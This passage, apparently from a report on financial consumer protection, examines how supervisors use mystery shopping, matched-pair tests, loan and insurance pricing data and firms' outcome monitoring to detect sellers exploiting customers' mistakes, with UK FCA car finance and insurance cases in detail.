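The FCA repeated the exercise at all nine providers, with 272 branch visits and 26 telephone calls. This time it used two invented characters, described in its *Basic Bank Accounts* (2026). One had no fixed address and no passport or driving licence, and the other was going through bankruptcy but had standard identification. The FCA scored staff on how they responded to the shopper's circumstances, whether they recognised eligibility, what they knew and explained, and how they handled identification. It rated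 34 per cent of the conversations poor or very poor. In 29 per cent of conversations, staff mentioned the account only after the shopper asked a prepared question, and in about 15 per cent they did not mention it even then.

Banks presumably earn less from accounts without fees or an overdraft, but the FCA did not claim that this was why staff did not mention them. One employee thought the accounts no longer existed, which sounds more like ignorance than a sales tactic.

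### What shoppers miss

GfK turned away anyone with more than £15,000 of unsecured debt, because a good adviser might simply tell them to repay it. It also excluded people with more than £150,000 in assets, whom a bank might refer to its service for wealthier clients. Both rules make sense in a study of investment advice, but the first removed some of the people whom bad advice could hurt most. One shopper had about £9,000 of credit card debt and was making only the minimum payments. The adviser knew this and still recommended an investment, which would probably have earned less than the debt cost. The FSA's results don't show whether a customer who owed £25,000 would have received better advice, because the problem would have been more obvious, or the same advice with worse consequences.

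Shoppers usually stop before they buy, so they miss what happens afterwards. In EIOPA's exercise, only 36 per cent received the key information document, a standard summary of a product's costs and risks. EIOPA could not say how many of the others would have received it if they had completed the purchase. CGAP suggests taking some scenarios through to the end. FCAC let its shoppers sign up if they wished, but only 15 opened an account or took a card.

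Some harm takes even longer to appear. Santander promised regular reviews with its more expensive portfolios, but the consultants who read the files found that in more than half of them nobody had booked one. A mystery shopper would have had to remain a customer for about a year to discover this. The same problem would arise with the credit card that makes its money from interest customers did not foresee, because they make the costly mistake only after the day they sign up.

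A mystery shopper posing as a new customer has no history with the firm, and so may never trigger a sales prompt that depends on past transactions. In 2018, the Financial Consumer Agency of Canada (FCAC) found that Canadian banks used algorithms to prompt staff to sell overdraft protection and balance insurance. FCAC's later mystery shopping partly avoided this problem by including shoppers who were already customers of the bank they tested. These shoppers could hear the sales pitch but could not see what had appeared on the employee's screen.

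European supervisors have begun to shop online as well. The European Banking Authority, EIOPA's counterpart for banks, says it coordinated 340 shops, 90 of them online, at 37 institutions for its 2023 exercise. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA report on mystery shopping exercise into personal loans and payment accounts* (2023), some lenders automatically increased loan amounts to cover bank fees without the customer's explicit consent. A shopper can detect such a default without establishing who chose it. In *EIOPA announces a new mystery shopping exercise*, Ghetu (2026) reported in April that EIOPA would devote its second exercise entirely to online sales, this time of non-life insurance such as home or car cover.

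### Cost and enforcement

CGAP describes mystery shopping as relatively inexpensive, though it can strain a supervisor with few staff. It can also be slow. EIOPA (2025) launched its first exercise in June 2023, finished the visits in November 2024 and published the results seven months later. By then some sellers may have changed their products or scripts. About a fifth of the visits were unusable.

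Whether a supervisor can punish a firm based on mystery shopping results depends on the country. CGAP notes that in some countries authorities may act only on formal inspections or complaints, so they can use the results to change policy but not to act against a named firm. EIOPA said from the start that its mystery shopping results were not meant for judging compliance.

Britain's FSA said its 2012 review was its first published mystery shopping exercise since one on payment protection insurance in September 2008. Its chief executive had promised in 2010 to do more mystery shopping, but Mortgage Solutions' *FSA fails mystery shopper promise* (2012) reported that it had done none since March 2010, based on a BBC freedom of information request. Sarah Brooks of Consumer Focus, a consumer body, told the BBC that mystery shopping might not provide "the hard evidence needed for enforcement action",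 but could give early warning of problems.

The Santander case suggests she was too pessimistic. After the 2012 review, all six firms agreed to retrain advisers and to look for past customers who had received poor advice, with an independent third party carrying out or overseeing the work. Santander stopped giving investment advice to new customers within days of hearing the results, and in March 2014 the FCA fined it £12.4 million. The Final Notice quotes advisers from the recordings, including one who said the bank's recommendations were "backed by the regulator". The FCA did not need to show that anyone had meant to mislead, and it classed the breaches as negligent or inadvertent.

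The FCA also relied on the consultants' reports and on the bank's internal audit, brochures and own mystery shopping. Santander had commissioned 66 visits in 2011 and 2012 and disciplined some of the advisers who did badly, but it never added up the results. If it had, it would have seen that only 65 per cent of the recommendations were suitable. Supervisors can easily request such records, which help establish what managers could have known.

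The other five firms stayed anonymous. Adam Phillips, who chaired the Financial Services Consumer Panel, complained in Your Money's *Banks giving poor advice must be identified, says consumer group* (2013) that this kept customers "in the dark". The FCA still does not publish individual firms' results from its mystery shopping of basic bank accounts.

After the 2020 shops, the FCA encouraged banks to improve, but in 2026 it found much the same failings. It did not publish comparable scores for 2020, so readers can't tell whether the banks had improved a little or not at all. This time the FCA has asked each of the nine banks for a remedial plan with a senior manager responsible for it, and the industry's trade body will review progress after six and twelve months.

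## Matched tests and testers with scripted biases

A supervisor can use a matched test to find out whether an adviser treats inexperienced customers differently. This is a mystery shop in which two testers differ in only one trait, so the supervisor can attribute any difference in treatment to that trait.

When the testers differ in susceptibility, the test closely follows the definition of exploitative targeting. Both testers describe the same finances and ask for the same thing, so the product's true value v is the same for each. One also gives the seller a reason to expect a mistake, for example by repeating a common misconception. If sellers make the harmful offer to that tester more often, the susceptibility changed the offer, whatever the sellers intended.

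### Counting the pairs

Suppose a supervisor sends 100 pairs of testers to 100 branches, with both members of a pair visiting the same branch. The numbers here are invented:

| | Other tester got the harmful offer | Other tester did not |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible tester got the harmful offer | 30 pairs | 22 pairs |
| Susceptible tester did not | 8 pairs | 40 pairs |

Staff made the harmful offer to 52 of the susceptible testers and 38 of the others, a gap of 14 percentage points. Both testers had the same result in 70 of the 100 pairs, so the gap comes entirely from the other 30. In 22 of those, only the susceptible tester received the offer, and in 8 only the other tester did, which gives (22 − 8) / 100 = 14 percentage points.

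A supervisor who counted only the 22 pairs and ignored the eight that went the other way would exaggerate the problem, because staff are inconsistent and some pairs will differ by chance. If susceptibility made no difference, each mismatched pair would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would come up about once in sixty tries. The 30 pairs in the top left corner are also bad for customers, but they are not evidence of targeting, since those branches made the harmful offer to both testers.

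Testing a single firm this way takes many visits. Even if every mismatched pair points in the same direction, the supervisor needs six of them to meet the usual 5 per cent significance level. If three pairs in ten are mismatched, as in the table, getting six takes about 20 pairs, or 40 visits to the firm. Real results will rarely be so one-sided, so the supervisor will usually need more visits.

### The CFPB's tests of small business lenders

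Supervisors have mostly used matched tests to look for discrimination. For the CFPB's *Matched-Pair Testing in Small Business Lending Markets*, the agency and the US Department of Justice sent Black and white testers to 25 bank branches in Fairfax County, Virginia, and 25 in Nassau County, New York, in 2023. The testers posed as well-qualified small business owners looking for credit and made 100 visits to 23 institutions. The Black testers fared worse, and creditworthiness cannot explain the difference. According to Mondaq's *CFPB Study Finds Differential Treatment in the Small Business Lending Market*, they had slightly stronger finances than the white testers, and in many tests both members of a pair met the same employee.

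Bank staff expressed interest in a loan application from 40 per cent of the white testers and 23 per cent of the Black testers, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases Study on Differential Treatment of Black and White Small Business* (2024). They also steered Black testers more often towards other products, such as business credit cards. The agencies also compared customer service and the information banks requested, but WBK's *CFPB Releases Report on Matched-Pair Testing in Two Small Business Lending Markets* reports less favourable treatment in only two of the four areas.

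With about 50 visits in each group, the gap in encouragement amounts to eight or nine visits. The CFPB called it statistically significant, but it narrowly misses the 5 per cent standard if the testers are treated as two unrelated groups rather than as matched pairs. The CFPB described the work as a pilot limited to two counties. The tests covered only about two branches per institution, so they provide evidence about those two local markets but almost no evidence about any particular bank.

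Still, a bank's lending data would not have revealed this problem, because people whom staff talk out of applying leave no application to examine. *Addressing the Gap in Consumer Protection for Small Business Consumers*, a statement to the CFPB, argued more generally that matched testing can uncover barriers that "raw data and surveys alone cannot detect".

Race is different from susceptibility, though, and a tester cannot change it between visits. Testing for racial bias therefore requires two people, who may also differ in accent, confidence or apparent education. Beliefs and knowledge are easier to test because the same person can pretend to have a particular belief or level of knowledge on one visit and not on the next.

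### Life insurance agents in India

Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, did this with life insurance agents in two Indian cities. They chose a market where bad advice was easy to recognise. Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a set period. Whole life and endowment policies combine cover with saving, and in India they were very poor value.

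For example, one policy from the insurer ICICI Prudential cost 15,140 rupees a year for ten years and paid 137,782 rupees at the end. A customer could instead have bought term insurance for 3,409 rupees a year and put the difference into government savings certificates. This would have produced 169,942 rupees, about 23 per cent more, with roughly ten times as much life cover over the ten years.

Agents had a strong reason to recommend the worse product. In one partnership between a bank and an insurer, first-year commission could reach 35 per cent of the premium on policies with a savings element and 25 per cent on term policies. At those rates, an agent would earn about 5,300 rupees on the first of the two ICICI options and 850 on the second.

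In sixty pilot visits, testers said they wanted cover against risk and preferred to save in a bank. Agents recommended term insurance alone in only 9 per cent of these visits.

The main experiment varied the testers' needs and beliefs separately across 557 visits. Some testers said they wanted to protect their families at an affordable cost, which called for term insurance. The others said they also wanted to save but lacked the discipline to do it on their own. Whole life insurance might suit them, because the penalties for missing a payment would push them to keep saving. Each tester then said they had heard that one of the two products might be good for them, and that product either matched their need or contradicted it.

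The table pools the results by need and belief, and gives the share of visits in which the agent's recommendation included any term insurance:

| | Had heard term was good | Had heard whole life was good |
|---|---|---|
| Needed term | 25% of 126 visits | 13% of 132 visits |
| Needed whole life | 12% of 154 visits | 2% of 145 visits |

The testers in the top row all needed term insurance, but those who said they had heard good things about the wrong product were about half as likely to have term recommended. Expressing a belief in term raised the rate by 12 points among testers who needed it and by 10 among those who did not. Needing term raised the rate by 13 points among testers who expressed a belief in it and by 11 among those who did not. So what customers said they had heard affected the advice about as much as what they needed.

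But most customers in this market got bad advice even when they held the right belief, though a mistaken belief made the advice somewhat worse. Agents did not recommend term insurance to three-quarters of the testers who needed it and asked about it. One agent responded to the idea by asking, "Are you planning on killing yourself?" When testers needed term insurance, whether or not they asked about it, 5 per cent of agents recommended it alone and 74 per cent recommended only whole life.

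### What else a script may signal

The economist James Heckman objected to matched tests because testers who follow identical scripts may still differ in ways that sellers notice. Anagol and colleagues could largely avoid this problem because they assigned scripts at random and had each tester play several, which let them compare the same tester's results across scripts. They did not tell the testers what they hoped to find. They also checked how well the testers kept to the script by sending them to an insurance agent who was secretly working with the researchers.

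When a tester's script expresses interest in whole life insurance, an agent may conclude that the customer wants help with saving and recommend it in good faith. If agents reasoned this way, they should have given less weight to the customer's belief when it contradicted the customer's stated need. Anagol and colleagues found no significant evidence of this, but their estimate is imprecise. Among customers who needed term insurance, the effect of the belief could plausibly have been anywhere from 9 points smaller to 13 points larger. Since the effect was only about 10 points, good faith could still explain part of it.

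Another experiment came closer to testing susceptibility on its own. In 217 visits, every tester asked for as much cover as possible and said they did not want an investment. Some added that they had shopped around and knew the main types of policy, while others said they did not understand life insurance very well. Agents included term insurance in 27 per cent of their recommendations to the knowledgeable testers and 18 per cent of those to the others. The difference was significant only at the looser 10 per cent level, and agents were no more likely to recommend term insurance alone to the knowledgeable testers. Anagol and colleagues acknowledge that agents may also have assumed that people who know about insurance tend to prefer term.

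### Customers who do not know what to ask

Bank staff can also disadvantage uninformed customers by saying nothing. In Giné and Mazer's *Financial (Dis-)Information*, trained testers asked about loans and savings accounts at financial institutions in Ghana, Mexico and Peru. According to slides by Giné, the study involved 76 low-income testers and 111 institutions, with the financial authorities of all three countries as partners. The scripts gave the testers different levels of experience. Some of the experienced testers mentioned an earlier offer at a high interest rate, and others mentioned one at a low rate. Testers also dressed formally on alternate visits, in case staff judged them by their clothes.

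Staff volunteered less than a third of a product's total cost and gave further cost information only when shoppers asked. The amount they volunteered was unrelated to how expensive the product was, so customers could not use it to identify cheaper loans. Staff rarely offered the cheapest product, which Giné and Mazer thought was most likely due to staff incentives.

An employee who answers every question honestly and volunteers nothing applies the same rule to everyone. But customers who have never heard of minimum-balance fees on savings accounts will not ask about them. They end up worse informed than customers who know these fees are common and ask, even though the employee never chose to treat anyone differently.

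A matched test can detect this only if the script lets the testers ask different questions. If the supervisor gives both testers the same list of questions to keep the comparison controlled, the uninformed tester will ask things that a real uninformed customer would not, and the difference will disappear. The supervisor also has to anticipate the relevant mistake. Human testers can try only a few scripts, but automated testers could try many more on a chatbot.

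Telling people to shop around may not solve the problem either. Giné and Mazer (2022) concluded in the published version of the study that customers given so little information would gain little by comparing offers.

### Pleasing the customer

Salespeople tend to agree with their customers, so a seller who goes along with a mistake may only be trying to be agreeable. The Indian results partly support this explanation. Some testers needed whole life insurance but had heard good things about term insurance, a mistake that could cost the agent money. An agent who cared only about commission would have corrected them, but agents recommended term insurance to 12 per cent of them, against 2 per cent of testers with the same need and no such belief.

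Anagol and colleagues suggest that contradicting customers may be a bad way to close a sale. Agents also had little to lose by agreeing, since they usually recommended term insurance in addition to whole life and the total premium they proposed hardly changed.

One can separate the two motives by comparing client mistakes that help the seller with those that hurt the seller. *The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012) reports an audit of American financial advisers designed around this comparison. Testers brought different portfolios to the meetings, and some of these portfolios chased returns by holding whatever had recently done well. Chasing returns is usually a mistake, but it suits advisers who earn more when clients trade and buy expensive funds.

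Other testers held company stock, typically shares in the client's own employer. That is risky because the client could lose job and savings together, and it earns an adviser little. A third portfolio consisted of index funds, which follow the whole market at very low cost. It was well diversified, so the client had nothing to correct, but it too was unprofitable for the adviser. Advisers with different motives should react differently:

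| If the adviser mainly wants to | Returns-chasing portfolio | Company stock | Low-fee index funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the client | Change it | Change it | Keep it |
| Please the client | Keep it | Keep it | Keep it |
| Earn more | Keep it | Change it | Change it |

A helpful adviser and a greedy one would both recommend selling company stock, so only their responses to the other two portfolios distinguish them. Mullainathan and colleagues found that advisers encouraged returns-chasing. They also pushed actively managed funds, which charge higher fees, even when the client already had a low-fee, well-diversified portfolio of index funds that an adviser who only wanted to be agreeable would have left alone.

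Even so, the index-fund result alone is not evidence of targeting, because an adviser who pushes expensive funds on everyone treats susceptible clients the same as others. The response to returns-chasing is closer to being evidence of it, because the adviser builds on a mistake the client was already making.

Under an effects test, a supervisor may only need to show that customers with a mistaken belief got worse offers, but to fix the problem it has to know the sellers' motive. If sellers are chasing commission, the firm should change how it pays them. If they are afraid to contradict customers, a new commission scheme may do little, and the firm needs to train them to correct mistakes and reward them when they do.

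### Sellers who do not know better

Sellers may also give bad advice because they believe it. The official study guide for Indian insurance agents described whole life insurance as a product that nobody could replicate, which the savings-certificate example contradicts. In a 2015 revision of their paper, Anagol and colleagues added a survey of agents and linked poor advice to limited product knowledge as well as commissions.

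Some testers who needed term insurance told the agent that a friend had recommended whole life. Others said the recommendation came from another agent they were thinking of buying from. Agents recommended term insurance in 19 per cent of visits when the tester mentioned another agent, compared with 9 per cent when the tester mentioned a friend. Ignorance alone does not explain this difference, because at least some agents evidently knew about the better product and brought it up when it might win them the sale. The numbers are small, roughly 11 of 57 visits against 7 of 75.

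From 1 July 2010, Indian law required agents to disclose their commission on unit-linked policies, a kind of life insurance that invests the customer's savings in shares. Testers asked about these policies in 257 visits before and after that date. Agents recommended them in 80 to 90 per cent of visits before the change and 40 to 65 per cent afterwards. They switched mostly to whole life policies, not to term insurance. Agents also earned high commissions on whole life policies but did not have to disclose them.

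Customers' needs had not changed on 1 July. Agents already had to disclose the total charges on unit-linked policies, so the only new information was the agent's share of those charges. An agent who sincerely thought these policies were best for the customer seems to have little reason to stop recommending them once that share was disclosed, except fear that the customer would refuse.

This was a comparison over time, not a randomised experiment, and more of the later visits were to agents of the state-owned insurer. Anagol and colleagues still estimated a fall of 19 points after adjusting for this and other differences between the visits. The fall was about 30 points among agents of state-owned insurers. Among private insurers' agents it was smaller and could have been due to chance. Testers who asked about commission got much the same advice as those who did not.

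An agent who sincerely believes in a bad product still harms the people who buy it. In that case, a supervisor should look at who trained the agent and who set the commission. If a firm taught its staff that a bad product had no substitute and then paid them more to sell it, the firm would struggle to argue, under a rule such as the UK's Consumer Duty, that it could not have foreseen the harm.

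## Sales, price and outcome data

A lender's records cover every loan it has made and what each borrower paid, while mystery shoppers and testers usually cover a few hundred conversations. Supervisors can order firms to hand over these records and then use outcome testing, which judges a firm by what happened to its customers instead of by its procedures.

The supervisor first decides what counts as a good outcome. For a loan, it might be that borrowers with the same credit risk pay about the same rate. Next it chooses a comparison group, such as borrowers whose broker had nothing to gain from charging them more. It then adjusts for cost and risk, because a lender that charges riskier borrowers more may only be covering its losses. If some customers still do badly after these adjustments, the supervisor has reason to investigate. A firm can dispute any of these choices, and will do so if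 billions of pounds depend on them.

### Commission on car loans

British car dealers often arrange loans for buyers, and the lenders pay them commission. The FCA started to review this market in 2017, partly because car buyers may give the loan little thought. It first read contracts between large lenders and their top dealers and found four main kinds of commission, according to its report *Our work on motor finance* (2019).

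With a flat fee, the broker (usually the dealer) earned the same amount whatever rate the customer paid. With "increasing difference in charges", the lender set a minimum rate, and the broker could charge more and earn a share of the extra interest. With "reducing difference in charges", the lender set a maximum rate, and the broker earned less if it gave the customer a lower one. Scaled commission varied with features of the loan, sometimes including its rate.

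The FCA then asked 20 lenders, which together had about 60 per cent of the market, for data on individual loans. It told each to supply a tenth of its 2017 agreements or 1,000 of them, whichever was fewer. The FCA's *Motor Finance Consumer Redress Scheme Technical Annex 1* (2026) puts the total for that year at 15,672 agreements. Lenders scored credit risk in different ways, so the FCA adjusted the scores to make them comparable.

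A simple comparison of average interest rates would have been misleading. Flat fees accounted for about 60 per cent of lending to the riskiest borrowers, while the two difference-in-charges arrangements accounted for about 75 per cent of lending in the middle of the risk range. Risky borrowers normally pay more, so flat-fee loans would have looked expensive and the comparison would have hidden some of the harm.

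The FCA therefore used a regression to estimate how interest costs vary with commission, holding constant the borrower's age, income and credit score, the size and length of the loan, its size relative to the car's value, the type of product, and the size and type of lender and broker. Under "reducing difference in charges" commission, a 1 per cent rise in the broker's earnings was associated with a 1.3 per cent rise in the customer's interest costs. The link was weaker for scaled commission and disappeared for flat fees.

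Under the reducing arrangement, a typical four-year loan of £10,000 carried about £1,100 more in interest when commission was at the 75th percentile than when it was at the 25th. The average borrower did not lose that much. To estimate the total cost to borrowers, the FCA calculated what they would have paid if brokers had earned only as much as on flat-fee loans. It concluded that the other three arrangements could be costing 560,000 customers £300 million a year, or roughly £540 each.

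The FCA also checked whether safer borrowers got better rates. They did on flat-fee loans, where credit scores explained about 69 per cent of the variation in interest rates. On loans with reducing difference in charges, credit scores explained almost none of the variation, so lenders could hardly argue that those customers were paying more because they were riskier.

After a consultation, the FCA banned discretionary commission, which lets the broker adjust the customer's rate to earn more, from 28 January 2021.

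### A second estimate

Courts later found that lenders had broken the law by not telling customers about commission, and the FCA needed to know how much borrowers had lost. For *CP25/27 Technical Annex 1*, published with a 2025 consultation, FCA economists used 227,867 loans made between January 2019 and the ban. They matched loans with discretionary commission to flat-fee loans of similar size, length, deposit and credit score, on cars in similar condition and through the same type of broker. They then ran a regression on the matched loans.

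Compared with a flat fee, interest rates were 20 to 22 per cent higher under reducing difference in charges and 21 to 24 per cent higher under scaled commission. These increases are relative, so a borrower who would have paid 10 per cent with a flat fee paid about 12 per cent.

The matching made a large difference. Without it, the gap for the reducing arrangement was 34 per cent. The gap for the increasing arrangement was 20 per cent without matching, but the FCA found no significant gap with matching. This fits poorly with the FCA's position in 2019, when it attributed half of the £300 million to this arrangement.

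The FCA thinks that by 2019 too few brokers used the increasing arrangement, and that their loans were too different from flat-fee loans for a fair comparison. This is plausible. The FCA reports that the arrangement made up about 23 per cent of lending in the 2017 sample but only 2 per cent in the later data, though the later data also include loans made after the ban. Even so, the second study did not confirm the largest part of the original estimate.

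If discretionary commission had pushed rates up, lenders that had used it should have cut their rates relative to other lenders after the ban in January 2021. The FCA estimated a relative fall of 1.76 percentage points, about a fifth of the average rate. But rates in the two groups seem to have moved differently even before the ban, so the FCA treated this result with caution.

None of these data show who haggled. The FCA assumed that good negotiators were spread fairly evenly across the commission arrangements, apart from differences that credit scores would capture. If so, the comparison between arrangements is fair. But a broker who charged the top rate to anyone who did not object would have charged it mostly to people who did not know the rate was negotiable. That would be exploitative targeting, but neither study can confirm it because neither measured what borrowers knew. It was enough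 for a ban that the FCA showed brokers' incentives raised prices beyond what risk could explain.

Averages can also hide a problem. Across all flat-fee loans, the FCA found no significant link between commission and the cost of credit. But among the roughly one quarter of them with the highest commission relative to loan size, each extra £1 of commission was associated with more than £1 of extra cost to the borrower. The FCA warned that its main estimates were also averages, and that some groups could have lost much more.

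It also wanted to test whether customers paid less when brokers told them about discretionary commission. Brokers had so rarely disclosed the commission adequately that there were too few loans to compare. The test therefore had low detection power, meaning a low chance of finding a real harm, so its inconclusive result is not evidence in the industry's favour.

### From estimate to compensation

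On 30 March 2026 the FCA set up a compensation scheme for loans made between April 2007 and November 2024. The FCA (2026) counted 12.1 million eligible agreements and expected lenders to pay £7.5 billion if three-quarters of eligible customers took part. For most loans made since April 2014, the lender estimates what the borrower would have saved if the rate had been 17 per cent lower, which is the cut needed to correct a rate that was 20 per cent too high. It then pays the average of that amount and the commission, plus interest, with a cap in about a third of cases.

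For older loans the FCA used a reduction of 21 per cent, although it had little data from those years. The figure was a compromise rather than a measurement, about midway between 17 per cent and the 26 per cent that would on average give borrowers back the whole commission. The FCA had some reason to go above 17 per cent, since respondents had supplied evidence that the more harmful kinds of discretionary commission used to be more common.

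Three lenders and a consumer organisation, Consumer Voice, have challenged the FCA's car finance redress scheme in the Upper Tribunal. The finance arm of Mercedes-Benz accused the FCA of starting "from the erroneous conclusion that such arrangements were harmful" and then looking for a justification (Norman, 2026, *FCA 'worked backwards' to justify car finance redress, say lenders*).

That accusation does not fit the 2019 study well, because the FCA's test could have favoured the lenders. A weak link between commission and interest would have suggested that other factors mattered more, and the FCA reported no link for flat fees. The FCA also invited outside economists to rerun its 2025 analysis on laptops in its London office, and it records that 29 people from 11 firms did so. The accusation is stronger for the older loans, where the FCA had to choose a figure with little data.

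The tribunal delayed the hearing to allow expert evidence and to make the FCA explain its calculations, according to Law360's *Tribunal Ruling On FCA Car Finance Redress Adds Uncertainty*. Business Quarter's *FCA identifies motor finance calculation errors* (2026) reported that, while preparing its response to the challenges, the FCA found it had put a small group of loans in the wrong category. The FCA initially estimated that correcting this would change the 17 per cent figure by less than one percentage point, up or down, and average compensation by less than £10.

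The error is small, but the comparison depends on labelling each loan with the right kind of commission, and the FCA relied on lenders for that information. Wraight (2026), in *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors*, reported that the FCA had asked Barclays to pause its settlement offers to customers. Parts of the scheme have been suspended since July 2026. The hearing is due to run from 16 February to 3 March 2027, so someone who overpaid on a loan in 2007 will have waited about twenty years.

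### Renewing home and motor insurance

The FCA studied home and motor insurance between 2018 and 2020. According to its *General insurance pricing practices*, most insurers built their prices from the customer's expected claims, their own costs, and a margin set for each customer. The margin is the part to compare, because expected claims already account for the customer's risk. For the *General Insurance Pricing Practices Market Study Interim Report Annex 1* (2019), 24 insurers and intermediaries supplied data on individual policies.

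Suppose an insurer expects to spend £190 a year on each of two neighbours, £150 on claims and £40 on service. It charges £180 to the one who has just joined and £290 to the one who has renewed for six years, so it expects to lose £10 on the first and make £100 on the second.

Oxera's *GI pricing practices market study* (2018) found that new customers typically paid less and that margins rose steadily the longer they stayed. The industry calls this price walking. The FCA found that 6 million policyholders paid high prices in 2018. If they had paid the average price for their risk, they would have saved £1.2 billion in total, about £200 each.

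People who paid more were mainly those who had stayed longer with their insurer, but Mondaq (2019) lists other characteristics, including age, knowing less about insurance and, for home policies, automatic renewal. Older customers had often stayed longer, so age may partly reflect length of stay. Oxera adds that a third of those who paid high prices had at least one characteristic of vulnerability, but this doesn't show a link between vulnerability and high prices unless the share was lower among people who paid low prices.

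The FCA found that most people were well informed, but a substantial minority did not know that a renewal price would often be higher, Mondaq reported. Some customers surely knew that they could save money by switching and decided that it wasn't worth the time. Those who didn't know were easy to target, because insurers aimed their price rises at customers who were less likely to switch. Some firms also made it hard to stop automatic renewal, according to Financial Institutions News.

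The insurers were selecting for inertia, which can come from being busy as well as from being mistaken. Their pricing is still closer to exploitative targeting than anything in the car loan data, because they set each customer's margin individually and people who knew less about insurance tended to pay more.

Insurers' profits would not have revealed any of this, because the FCA found no evidence that they were excessive overall. This suggests that much of the money from loyal customers paid for discounts to new ones. Such a cross-subsidy can leave customers as a group no worse off while taking £200 from each of several million people. Most of the £1.2 billion was therefore probably a transfer between customers, so the FCA could not return it to some of them without others paying more.

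The FCA's remedy, in force since January 2022, bars an insurer from charging a renewing customer more than it would charge the same person as a new customer. Huntswood's *General insurance pricing practices final report* notes that the comparison applies within the same sales channel. A supervisor can check compliance by comparing the two prices, without having to identify the mistaken customers. But an insurer can still set a higher margin for people it expects to accept one, as long as it treats new and renewing customers alike.

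### Loss rates and claims ratios

For some products, a supervisor can learn a lot from the percentage of customer accounts that lose money. A contract for difference lets a customer bet on the price of a share, currency or commodity without owning it, usually with borrowed money that magnifies gains and losses. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates national securities supervisors in the EU, reported in 2018 that 74 to 89 per cent of retail accounts typically lost money on these contracts. It then required each firm to publish its own percentage in its advertising. An account counts as losing if its trades over the past 12 months add up to a loss after costs.

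The percentage of accounts that lose money does not measure the amount of harm, because an account that lost €5 counts the same as one that lost €50,000. Nor does it show whether those customers made a mistake. Most people who buy lottery tickets lose, for example, and generally expect to. To infer exploitation from a loss rate of 80 per cent, a supervisor also needs evidence that many of the losing traders had expected to win. However, a high rate across many firms and years does rule out bad luck as the explanation.

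For insurance, the equivalent is the claims ratio, which divides the claims an insurer pays by the premiums it collects. Car dealers often sell guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance as an add-on, which covers the difference between what the main insurer pays for a written-off car and what the owner originally paid or still owes. In 2023 the FCA reported that only 6 per cent of GAP premiums was paid out in claims, and that some firms paid up to 70 per cent of the premium in commission. In early 2024 several insurers agreed to pause sales.

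On average, insurers have to pay out less in claims than they collect in premiums, because they have other costs, and a customer who could not afford a loss may reasonably pay extra to avoid it. But when only 6 per cent of premiums is paid out in claims, a buyer would have to value each £1 of expected claims at nearly £17 for the policy to be worth its price. Few people could justify that for the shortfall on a car loan, so in the model's terms, the price p was almost certainly above the true value v for most buyers.

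A low claims ratio can have other causes, such as customers who forget that they are covered or an insurer that rejects valid claims. Those are problems too, but they need different remedies. For insurance against rare disasters, a supervisor should look at many years of claims together, since a year without a disaster will have few claims whatever the price.

### What firms measure for themselves

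A supervisor cannot run a large study of every product, so the Consumer Duty requires firms to monitor their own customers' outcomes. The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (July 2026) draws on board reports, replies to the FCA's information requests and a survey of 56 firms.

Firms measured complaints, customer feedback, how many customers left, missed service standards, and the results of file checks. One firm also looked at its rejected applicants and found that certain marketing channels were sending it many people without enough income or savings, so it stopped working with two paid affiliates. Another, which sold high-risk products, compared customers' deposits with their declared income, individually reviewed anyone above a threshold, and closed the accounts of people who were borrowing to trade. This check seems a better safeguard than a published loss rate, because it identifies particular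 customers before they lose everything.

A few firms used AI in this work. One used a chatbot to send customers to the right support team and look for keywords that might indicate vulnerability. After the firm introduced in-app chat and then this chatbot, its average first response time fell from 22 hours to under two minutes. Another firm tried an AI tool that predicted where its communications might confuse or mislead different groups of customers. On a handful of communications that the firm had already tested on people, the tool's results largely matched those of the earlier tests.

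Neither example is strong evidence about outcomes. An answer given in two minutes can still be wrong, and a handful of documents is too few to show that the tool would catch a misleading page that people had not already tested. The FCA presented such tools as a supplement to human review. A smaller firm used software to record client meetings because its staff's notes were inconsistent. Such recordings could also expose an adviser who enters a false investment term in a file.

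The FCA criticised firms that relied on a narrow set of indicators, especially ones that show harm only after it has happened. Some smaller firms tracked complaints or occasional feedback without linking them to any particular risk. Others set a threshold for complaints but could not explain why that number separated good outcomes from bad. A customer who does not know that a neighbour pays £110 less for the same insurance has no reason to complain. Satisfaction scores also miss problems that customers do not notice. Many of the Canadian mystery shoppers gave a good rating to visits in which staff had recommended the wrong card.

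Some firms used conversion rates, the share of people who go on to buy, as a stand-in for good customer outcomes. Conversion is a very poor measure of outcomes because people also buy things that they overrate. If an optimiser learns to sell more by exploiting customers' errors, the conversion rate rises and the firm will report to its board that outcomes have improved. The FCA objected that these firms had not defined what a good or poor outcome was. Without a definition, a manager can pick whichever measure looks best without being dishonest.

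Even a good measure can miss a problem if the firm reports only the average. Suppose a firm has 100,000 customers and overcharges 1,000 of them by £300 each. The average overcharge across all customers is £3, which is too small to notice among ordinary price changes. The problem is obvious if the firm reports those 1,000 customers separately, but it has to know which group to separate.

One firm in the FCA's review put all its vulnerable customers in a single group, whether they were in poor health, had little money or had recently been through something like a bereavement. It said the numbers were too low to divide further. Small numbers are a problem because in a group of 20 people, a few unusual cases can make the results look alarming or hide a serious problem. A supervisor can sometimes solve this by pooling the same data from many firms, as the FCA did for car loans and insurance. Pooling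 does not help if the harm comes from one firm's software and affects only a few of its customers.

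## Records of who was shown which offer

Sales and outcome data leave out people who turned the offer down and people who never received it, so they cannot show whom the firm approached. Suppose half the people in a town are susceptible, and so are 200 of the 300 people who hold a bad credit card. The issuer may have sent the offer to 1,000 susceptible people, of whom 20 per cent accepted, and 1,000 others, of whom 10 per cent accepted. Or it may have sent the offer to 2,000 susceptible people and 1,000 others, and 10 per cent of each group accepted. The issuer approached susceptible people at a higher rate only in the second case, but its list of cardholders is the same in both.

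In *Behavioral Cross-Selling*, Robinson, Russel and Shi (2025) found that American store cards accounted for only 17 per cent of balances in a large credit bureau sample but 45 per cent of missed minimum payments, which trigger late fees. Retailers seem to earn a good deal from forgetful customers, but these figures don't show whether retailers picked those customers out or offered the card to everyone at the till.

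Researchers see the offers themselves by collecting direct mail from households, searching online platforms' public ad archives, asking volunteers to share records of the ads they see, or buying ads and checking who receives them. Most of this work was designed to find problems other than exploitation. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of algorithms and found that 50 looked mainly for discrimination or for distortion, such as a search engine favouring certain news outlets. The evidence is therefore mostly about race, sex, age and education, which only roughly indicate how susceptible someone is.

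### Credit card offers by post

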